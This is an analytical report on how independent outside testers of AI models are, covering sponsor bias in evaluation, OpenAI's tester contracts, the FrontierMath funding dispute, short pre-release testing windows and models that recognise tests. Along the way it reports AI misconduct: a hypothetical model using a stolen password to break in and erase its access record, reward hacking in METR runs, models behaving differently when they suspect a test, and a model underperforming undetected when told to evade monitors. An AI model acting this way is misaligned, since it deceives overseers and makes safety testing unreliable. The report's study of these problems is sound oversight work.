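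All the clients who answered the questions on constructive influence had used it at least once, and 84% had also used some destructive form. Of 27 clients, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase evaluative sentences, eight to leave parts out, and seven to make the presentation more positive. Eleven of 30 said their proposed amendments had delayed an evaluation. Clients who had been dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to have used destructive influence. Four of 18 clients said they had reacted to such dissatisfaction at least once by telling an evaluator that they would not consider them for future work. One had threatened not to publish the report.

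The researchers sent more than 55,000 emails but got only 62 usable cases, which they say are not representative. Some requests to rephrase a sentence will also have corrected real errors. Still, clients had little reason to invent such behaviour, and their accounts match what evaluators describe. None of the 32 clients who answered a question about complaints recalled an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure. If evaluators rarely object, a client can easily believe that its comments were ordinary feedback.

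### Whether programs look better when developers run the study

Surveys cannot measure how far pressure moves the results. For that, researchers compare effect sizes, which put the results of different studies on a common scale. The usual formula is:

effect size = (program group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around the average. Suppose pupils who use a reading program average 104 points on a test, similar pupils without it average 100, and the standard deviation is 20. The effect size is 4/20, or 0.2, which would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020) points out that these thresholds are based on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates, and that good field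 studies in education often find effects that are small by this convention, or no effect. A modest bias could therefore make a weak school program look like one of the better ones.

In *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews research on education programs. They found substantially larger average effects when the developer had carried out or commissioned the evaluation than when an independent party had. They conclude that the programs developers evaluated were not simply more effective, and present evidence against the explanation that developers with good products are more willing to pay for a study.

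Across 300 randomised trials of programs meant to stop individuals reoffending, evaluators with great influence over how the program ran reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. In schools, *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* found significantly larger reductions in bullying when the developer took part in the evaluation. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion. An Updated Systematic Review* found an average effect of 0.055 when the evaluators had no part in designing or running the program, which was the lowest for any type of evaluator and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

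Some comparisons find no reliable gap. The criminologist Manuel Eisner and his colleague Humphreys found larger effects in studies of parenting programs where a conflict of interest was likely, but *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* notes that the difference was not significant. Across 42 evaluations of police crime-prevention strategies, closer involvement by the evaluator was not associated with larger effects. None of these comparisons assigned sponsors at random, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the gap. By contrast, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat randomly assigned how pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

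### Bias or better delivery

Eisner considered two explanations for these gaps, both of which Sherman and Strang (2009) set out in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*. On the "cynical view", developers with money or convictions at stake analyse the data in ways that favour their program. On the "high fidelity view", the program works better when its developer is present because staff are more likely to deliver it correctly. A buyer who runs the program as carefully as the developer did could get the same result if delivery explains the gap, but not if bias made the program look better than it was.

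Eisner had listed four programs that did well in their developers' trials and badly in independent ones. Sherman and Strang replied with a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice conferences, which bring offenders together with their victims to discuss the crime. Independent evaluators found better results for this program than its developers did. The four trials in Canberra that Sherman and Strang analysed themselves had an average effect on reconvictions of zero. Eight trials that independent teams analysed, seven in the UK and one in Indianapolis, had an average effect of −0.19, which means fewer reconvictions.

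Sherman and Strang concede that the trials differed in other ways. For example, Canberra's police leadership kept changing, while the other sites were more stable. Sherman and Strang also had a stake in the argument, as developers answering a charge against developers. In the UK trials, they report, the government invited them to comment on the independent evaluator's draft, and Sherman recommended adding an analysis of how often offenders were reconvicted, rather than only whether they were. The evaluator, Joanna Shapland, agreed, and the new analysis showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. The suggestion may well have been sound, but it came from a developer and helped the program. Sherman and Strang say that almost none of the history they recount had appeared in any written report.

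They also argue that independent evaluators can be biased against a program, either because they are hostile to it or because a negative result attracts more attention. Their example is an experiment in Kansas City, which reported that police patrols had no effect on crime. It covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to detect even a substantial effect on a particular crime, and in their view it misled the field for almost two decades. A check for bias should therefore look for bias against a program as well as in its favor.

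To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to separate the people who deliver a program from the people who measure its results. Effects should shrink whenever outsiders do the measuring if bias is the cause, or whenever outsiders run the program if delivery is the cause. In the UK restorative justice trials, the developers delivered the program, an outsider measured the results, and the benefit survived. That somewhat favours the delivery explanation, but there were no trials at the same sites with the roles reversed.

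Records of how well staff delivered a program give mixed evidence. Independent researchers found that Project ALERT, an American course to prevent drug use, had no effect overall, but did have one on smoking and marijuana use where the adults leading the groups were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This fits the high fidelity view. Independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a program for teenagers at high risk of drug use, found that it did harm, and that the harm grew as staff followed the program more closely, so better delivery would not have improved the result.

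In education research, tests written by the researchers also consistently produce larger effects than independent tests, even after analysts allow for study design and quality of delivery. Careful delivery alone cannot explain this, although the researchers' tests may match what the program taught more closely. Bias and better delivery probably both contribute, in proportions that vary by field. Wolf and colleagues' evidence rules out one other explanation, that developers evaluate better programs, but it does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to bias.

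### What carries over to model testing

The percentages describe program evaluators and are not estimates for AI testers. But AI testers face the same incentives whenever a client reads the draft first and may offer more work later, and the evidence on program evaluators suggests where to look for the effects of those incentives.

Clients and sponsors mostly press evaluators to change wording and emphasis, and a statement about funding does not reveal those changes. Suppose a tester writes that a model "gave usable help on most of the tasks", and the developer proposes "gave some help on a range of tasks". Both sentences may be defensible, but if the tester publishes the second, a reader who knows that the tester took no money still cannot tell that the wording changed. To find that out, someone would have to compare the draft with the published version, or the tester would have to publish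 the developer's comments and its own replies.

Given the LSE results, the choice of questions deserves at least as much attention. If a developer asks a tester to look only at biology, the tester may report its findings honestly and still leave the model's hacking ability unexamined. Readers would learn more from a list of the tests that the testers proposed and the developer rejected than from another assurance that the testers wrote their own conclusions.

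The pressure on a tester also depends on which of the developer's staff comment on the draft. Safety researchers may protect the tester, much as research managers protected academics in Whitehall, while staff responsible for the product or its publicity have more reason to want a passage softened. The academics also had university careers that rewarded independence. A firm that only tests models for a few developers has no comparable outside reward.

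Eisner's two explanations, bias and better delivery, should be easier to tell apart in tests for dangerous abilities than in schools. A school program's developer wants a high score, and its help with delivery also tends to raise the score, so either explanation could account for a good result. An AI developer that wants its model to appear safe would prefer a low score on a test of hacking or bioweapons knowledge, but competent help from its engineers, such as fixing faulty tools or switching off refusals, would usually raise the score. If outsiders with good access repeatedly found more danger than the developer's own tests did, better delivery by the developer could not explain the difference. The comparison would be less clear for a company that gains from making its model seem powerful.

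Schmidli and colleagues asked clients about publishing a formal client response with the evaluation, a remedy that testers could easily adopt. Only 18% of the American clients and 12% of the Swiss ones thought it would help prevent disputes. Even so, it would let a developer object to a finding publicly and give it less excuse to ask the tester to change the text.

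## OpenAI's contract terms for outside testers, and the FrontierMath funding dispute

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The terms require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing results from an unreleased model, and sometimes from a released one. A year earlier, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had signed a contract that barred it from naming OpenAI as the funder of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. A dispute followed, and the case is the best-documented failure to disclose funding in AI testing.

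### What testers agree to

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from at least two contracts. In one, the tester is a "Supplier" who performs services for OpenAI, and in another, a "Researcher". The Researcher contract is more generous, but OpenAI does not explain which testers sign which contract.

The Supplier contract requires the tester to keep secret the contract's terms, the tester's own "work product" (which presumably includes its scores and draft report), and whatever it learns about OpenAI's business, products and technology. The outputs of unreleased models are also confidential, as is anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. The contract exempts information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it.

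A model counts as unreleased if the general public does not have it when the tester proposes to publish. This applies separately to each version and snapshot, and testers often work with versions that the public never gets. For example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Under the Supplier wording, results from the railfree version would stay confidential even after the final checkpoint was released.

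A Supplier may use its work for research, publication or teaching if the use is not commercial, discloses nothing confidential without advance written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The Supplier needs that approval even if the text contains nothing confidential. The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's review and does not limit it to confidentiality and accuracy, the grounds OpenAI gives in public. The excerpts do not define "commercial", so a company that sells security testing might not know whether it could show its published findings to a prospective client.

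A Researcher can publish results of non-commercial research on a publicly available version without OpenAI's approval, but needs written approval to publish results from any other version. The duty of secrecy expires two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. It is not obvious when the two years begin for a result the tester produced itself, or whether OpenAI could call an unreleased model's abilities a trade secret.

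The Researcher contract exempts information that the tester develops independently, but only if the people who develop it have never had access to OpenAI's proprietary information. A testing team therefore could not escape the restriction by repeating its own experiment. The tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, after trying to limit the disclosure and letting OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

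OpenAI says it offers to pay assessors because the field needs stable funding, and that those who decline payment do so because of their organisational philosophy. Its rule that payment cannot depend on the results removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but OpenAI makes no similar promise about future invitations.

### An alarming result, before and after release

Suppose a tester receives a snapshot of an unreleased model in March and gives it a routine coding task. The model finds an employee's password, uses it to enter a system without permission, and deletes the record of its access. The tester can tell OpenAI immediately, but what it can tell anyone else depends on which contract it signed and what OpenAI does with the model.

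| Situation | Supplier contract | Researcher contract |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet released the model | Nothing without OpenAI's written permission | Nothing without written permission, unless a law or court requires it |
| OpenAI releases the March snapshot unchanged | A non-commercial report, if OpenAI approves it in writing | A non-commercial research report on the public version, without approval |
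| OpenAI releases a later version | Only what OpenAI permits about the March snapshot | Only what OpenAI permits about the March snapshot, until the two years end |
| OpenAI never releases the model | Only what OpenAI permits, with no end date in the published excerpts | Only what OpenAI permits, until the two years end |

Before a model's release, the tester could not warn another organisation that was about to test it. The published excerpts also contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator, although whistleblower laws may override a contract in some places.

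The most likely outcome, and probably the most awkward, is a report on a later version. OpenAI might retrain the model in April, release it in May, and let the tester publish an accurate report that the public version behaves well. But readers would not learn that an earlier snapshot had broken into a system and concealed the evidence, so they could not ask whether the retraining had removed the tendency or only hidden it. Ernest House's warning about contractualism applies directly here.

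If OpenAI never releases the model, it may not publish a system card that would prompt outsiders to ask questions, even if its own staff use the model every day. The Researcher's two-year limit would help people studying what happened more than people deciding what to do about the model.

### How the terms fare on the six tests

OpenAI says its terms are meant to maintain security, protect its intellectual property and let it correct factual mistakes. It says that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share confidential material, such as a model's private reasoning or a version that refuses no requests, and that this access needs strict controls. These are good reasons for some restrictions. Testers usually do better work when they can read a model's reasoning, so the agreements may improve competence, one of the six tests of independence.

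However, none of the three reasons requires a veto over the whole text. OpenAI and the tester could agree beforehand on what to leave out, and OpenAI could publish a reply to anything else it disputed. OpenAI's terms therefore fail the test of who controls the report, no matter how reasonably OpenAI uses its veto.

There is some evidence that OpenAI uses its right to review reports reasonably. METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, and a METR staff member, Lucas Sato, later listed what it had removed from the public report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as a formal means of oversight. Such lists are useful to readers, and other testers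 could publish them too. But outsiders still have to take METR's word that the missing passages did not matter.

The choice of reviewers is more worrying. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out on the day OpenAI published its terms, METR said that OpenAI's "comms and legal team" had to review and approve the text. Lawyers clearly have a role in protecting confidential information, but communications staff, like the policy officials in the LSE study, have more reason to want a passage softened.

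The Supplier contract limits how fully testers can disclose their ties to OpenAI, because its terms are confidential. METR tells readers about its agreement, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts. Still, a tester should not need the developer's permission to explain the conditions of its work.

The excerpts do not mention withdrawal. Even if a tester can withdraw, it could hardly explain why without revealing something confidential, so the terms also fail the test of freedom to decline. The excerpts offer no protection from reprisal beyond the payment rule. Control of design is harder to judge, because the excerpts do not show who sets the questions or what happens if OpenAI refuses the access that a method requires. The full contracts may contain protections that OpenAI did not publish, though it would have had good reason to publish them.

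### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, with hundreds of original math problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch kept the problems unpublished to keep models from seeing the answers during training. It required the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign non-disclosure agreements and to avoid email and shared online editors when working on them.

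On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had run the test itself. A few hours before the presentation, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Epoch had not mentioned OpenAI in the four earlier versions, and it did not explain in the new line that OpenAI had access to the problems.

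In January, a contractor for Epoch published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the discussion site LessWrong. The contractor wrote that many contributors to the problems had not known about the funding, and that Epoch had not told them even on the day of the o3 presentation. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder. Most had apparently believed that only Epoch would use the problems.

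Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder's identity or its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming the lab, but had not done so systematically.

Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received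 it only shortly before the o3 presentation.

Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's secrecy clause explains why the mathematicians weren't given OpenAI's name, but many of them were told nothing about the sponsor. Epoch could have prevented that on its own by including a standard disclosure paragraph in its invitations.

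### Whether the secrecy mattered

The failure to disclose OpenAI's role mattered to the mathematicians regardless of what OpenAI did with the problems. Some of them might have refused to help an AI company measure and improve its models, or asked for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. They could not make that choice without knowing who the client was. Not telling them clearly fell short of the evaluation profession's norms on disclosing who funded the work and who requested it.

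It is less clear whether the secrecy also made the o3 score misleading. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

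Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought that a promise not to train on the problems was too narrow. A developer with constant access to a benchmark can test dozens of experimental models on it and keep only the changes that raise the score. This fits the final model to the benchmark without training on any of the problems. McAleese said this had not happened with o1 or o3, but outsiders could not check. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that even a written agreement would be reassuring, for the same reason.

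The 50 held-out problems were supposed to provide an independent check. Besiroglu had written as though they already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing them. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that they would be no check because OpenAI, which would own the questions and could see them in advance, could pay mathematicians to work out the answers. He also pointed out that no rival company would get the same preview.

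Romer is right that a held-out set is meant to make trust in the developer unnecessary. But paying people to solve the 50 problems would have been deliberate cheating, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did it. Accidental overfitting is more likely, and withholding the solutions does make that harder. Romer also expected that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch has since published its own FrontierMath results, which differ from OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that the difference may be because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing power or a different subset of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*).

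### What Epoch has changed

Epoch AI now discloses much more about what OpenAI can see. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a smaller and harder set, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions and has not seen the other 20, which largely addresses Romer's objection.

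Epoch also reports scores separately by whether OpenAI had access to the problems. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the held-out sets are small. The ten-point gap in the main set has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the results are consistent with a sizeable advantage or none.

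OpenAI still uses FrontierMath to advertise its models, and cited a score of 98% on Tier 4 when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If that score covers the problems OpenAI has never seen, early access can explain very little of it. As with o3, readers need to know which problems the score covers and who ran the test.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for FrontierMath in 2024/25 and for two further pieces of work in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. In it, Epoch commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data access, and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. The list gives amounts for most donations but not for commissioned work, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

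Newer projects have better terms. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded a benchmark of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Epoch sells access to the programs that check the answers, and promises to sell it to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. OpenAI is a customer, but it no longer gets a private preview.

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and said it would publish the results whatever they were. It then published a score of 2% on Tier 4, noting that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. METR, by contrast, takes no money from OpenAI but needs OpenAI's approval to publish. These two cases suggest that readers learn more from knowing who could have blocked a report than from knowing who paid for it.

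Disclosing a benchmark's sponsors does not ensure that its problems are free of errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy probably makes such errors harder to find, because few outsiders are allowed to see the problems.

### Whether OpenAI's terms have changed

OpenAI has said much more about testing since November 2025, but mostly about method. The main document, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), recommends that testers explain what claim an evaluation supports and how they checked that the result was valid. It does not cover approval, publication rights or payment.

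Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may fail a long task in a simple harness and complete it in a better one. More computing can also raise scores. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as many tokens in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI recommends that testers describe a score that is still rising at the limit as a lower bound on what the model can do.

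OpenAI also asks testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This probably helps more than it interferes, because testers can still use other harnesses and a weak harness would understate what the model can do. But it gives OpenAI a say in the design of the test, and testers should also report the results from their own harnesses.

The validity checks include looking for faulty problems and for tasks that a model has seen before. OpenAI's advice that testers prefer private or newly written tasks is sound. FrontierMath's contributors thought they were writing tasks of this kind.

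Testers also check for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI rightly says such a figure is much more useful when readers can see which successes the testers disqualified and why.

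This advice is hard to reconcile with the contracts. Readers often need to see the model's output or reasoning as evidence, and both are confidential if the version is unreleased. METR removed passages from its GPT-5 report, including extracts from the model's reasoning. OpenAI does say that its list of what reports should include is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but under the published terms OpenAI decides what is confidential.

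OpenAI seems to have kept the approval rule after the new guidance. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published a month after the playbook, has the same notice as its November 2025 report, disclosing a standard non-disclosure agreement and review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, after its models had reached the public internet and exceeded the intended limits in two outside evaluations. At the testing company Irregular, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a misconfigured test environment allowed the model to break into the real one. OpenAI said the review would cover the scope of tests, isolation from the internet, the handling of passwords, monitoring, and how testers report incidents, but did not list publication. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with evaluators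 who work inside the company are separate and have their own limits on what the evaluators can say.

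## Testing in the weeks before a model's release

Contracts determine what testers may publish, but how much they can find depends on how long they have the model. Most outside testing of a new model happens during the pre-deployment window, when the developer gives testers access before release. Many documented windows from 2025 and 2026 lasted between three working days and about two weeks, which limits what even a skilled and honest tester can conclude.

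### How a window works

The developer chooses when testing starts, which version of the model testers can use, and when to release the model to the public. Testers normally send tasks to the model over the internet and never hold a copy of it. When US government testers assessed GPT-5.5's hacking skills before its release in April 2026, OpenAI let them switch to a version that refused less often whenever the launch version refused.

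METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how the usable time in a two-week testing window can shrink. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and access to the model's visible reasoning the next day. METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model any incentive to hide its reasoning. METR received a second checkpoint on November 7, and OpenAI answered the most important questions on November 10. On November 11, OpenAI said that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12, it warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14, two days after the warning.

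METR produced the results in its report after OpenAI mentioned the bug, except for those about the early checkpoint, so it had about two days to produce the later results that appeared in its draft. OpenAI was right to mention the bug, and the log contains no sign of bad faith. But METR read the model's reasoning in only 81 runs, did not finish a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own coding tool, and did not independently check OpenAI's answers to its questions.

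### Documented windows

Developers and testers sometimes publish the dates of pre-release testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects many of them, though its author compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives another, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6.

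| Model | Release | Tester | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, on an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, with the bug notice on the ninth day | METR |
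| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days | *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days, on an early snapshot | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days, on two checkpoints | SecureBio |

These cases may not be typical, because developers often do not disclose how long testers had. The testing of GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to have been one of the better cases. In *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's Elizabeth Barnes told Transformer that OpenAI had given outside testers much more access than usual, and that this had made METR's evaluation more meaningful.

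In April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the shorter testing time with the six months allowed for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

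The table supports the claim about days. The comparison with GPT-4 is less exact, because OpenAI began recruiting a wide range of outside experts about seven months before that release, but no one organisation necessarily had the model throughout. Testing windows were also short before 2025. METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for six days in September 2024, according to the same list of timelines. The drop from months to days therefore seems to have come earlier than the press reports imply, and the windows have since varied without steadily shortening.

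### What testers can conclude from a few days of runs

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model sabotages its user's work, and sees no sabotage in n runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

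Suppose the developer allows ten runs at a time and each takes two hours. That allows 12 runs a day in each slot, or 10 × 12 × 5 = 600 runs in five days. If the model doesn't sabotage its user in any of them, its sabotage rate is below about 0.5%. But this is an average over the situations the tester tried. If the tester spread the runs evenly over 20 scenarios, each got 30, and the upper bound on the rate in any one scenario is 10%. A model could sabotage its user fairly often in one scenario and never in the other 19, and still have an average rate under 0.5%.

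This also assumes nothing goes wrong. If the developer replaces a faulty version after three days, only the last 240 runs test the model the public will get. That leaves 12 runs per scenario and a bound of more than 20%.

Real samples can be even smaller. As part of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran three scenarios ten times each, giving the model a motive to blackmail someone, leak documents or let an executive die. The model never took the harmful action. With no harmful actions in ten runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate in a given scenario is below about 26% (3/n gives a slightly higher limit for so few runs). METR warned that its sample was very limited.

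A tester looking for a dangerous ability can miss it in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded once. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester with time for only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing only failures.

A developer that cannot offer more days could offer more capacity. With 100 slots instead of ten, the same five days would give 6,000 runs and a bound of 1% for each of the 20 scenarios. However, people still have to check the runs. METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and decided that 14 were real cases of cheating.

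These judgements can change the result far more than they did for GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the runs with cheating, it got 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's scores from other tests and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

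### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. If the model can recognise a test, a clean result may show only that it behaves well when tested.

During its three days with Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute examined whether the model could tell when it was being tested. When asked about a single interaction, the model correctly identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Suppose a model recognised tests at that rate while working and always behaved well when it did. Only about 16 of the 30 runs in a scenario would then show its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would rise from 10% to about 18%. The tester could not easily pick out those 16 runs, because Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would give a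 useful bound.

OpenAI's models raise the same problem. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 wrote that it suspected it was in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when instructed to evade its monitors. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caveat that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

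### Apollo Research's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement, co-written by Apollo, that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

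Apollo followed the American Evaluation Association's principles for evaluators whose methods could mislead. It also met the standard of being free to decline, since it withdrew and explained why in Anthropic's own document. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the explanation. Apollo's withdrawal avoided giving readers false reassurance, but Anthropic released the model without the missing evidence.

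The UK AI Security Institute chose to report the results it had. It found no sabotage of safety research in its tasks, but warned that the model might sabotage such research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. This is a reasonable way to handle a short testing window, and it gives readers more information than a refusal does. However, the institute's summary in the system card omits the number of runs, so readers cannot work out how high the true rate of sabotage could be.

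Program evaluators use an evaluability assessment to find out early whether a useful evaluation is possible. Joseph Wholey, an American evaluation researcher, developed the procedure with colleagues at the Urban Institute in the 1970s, after finding that many federal programs were not ready for the evaluations that officials wanted. The evaluator asks whether the program's goals are agreed and realistic, whether it is clear what information people need, whether the data can be obtained, and whether the intended users will be willing and able to act on the findings. If the labour ministry had kept no record of applicants who lost the lottery for training places, the evaluator would discover this before anyone paid for a year of follow-up.

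Apollo's preliminary tests served much the same purpose. The main obstacle was the data, because the model's apparent suspicion that it was being tested made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Wholey's question about users also raises a problem for testing before deployment, since a developer that has already fixed a release date can do little with a finding that arrives after it.

Testers would gain more from asking these questions before the testing window opens. They could agree with the developer on the claim they want to test, the number of runs it requires, and how often the model would have to recognize that it was being tested for the results to be inconclusive. An earlier version of the model would often be good enough for a trial. If the trial failed, testers might still have time to build better experiments. If they didn't have time, both sides would already have agreed on what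 counted as a failed test.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues argue that access has three parts: how much time testers have, how deeply they can examine the model, and how much the developer tells them about it. With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, a tester can examine the model's full internal workings and retrain it.

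The paper combines depth and information into three levels, and links them to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories should give outside testers "appropriate" access. That may mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but the Code does not define these terms in practical detail. Charnock and colleagues propose a reading:

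| Level | Model access and information | Reading of the EU Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

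Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. If a failure depends on a single word choice, a tester who can see the probability the model gives each word may find a 1% risk in one query. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 300 runs without a failure to rule out that risk. Seeing the probabilities helps less with long tasks, where a failure may depend on thousands of choices.

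White-box access also helps testers evaluate models that recognise tests. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test and then repeated some of its own evaluations, which a tester limited to questions and answers could not have done. Anthropic concluded that recognition may modestly reduce bad behaviour in tests, and that Opus 4.6 would have behaved only slightly worse if it had been much less suspicious that it was being tested.

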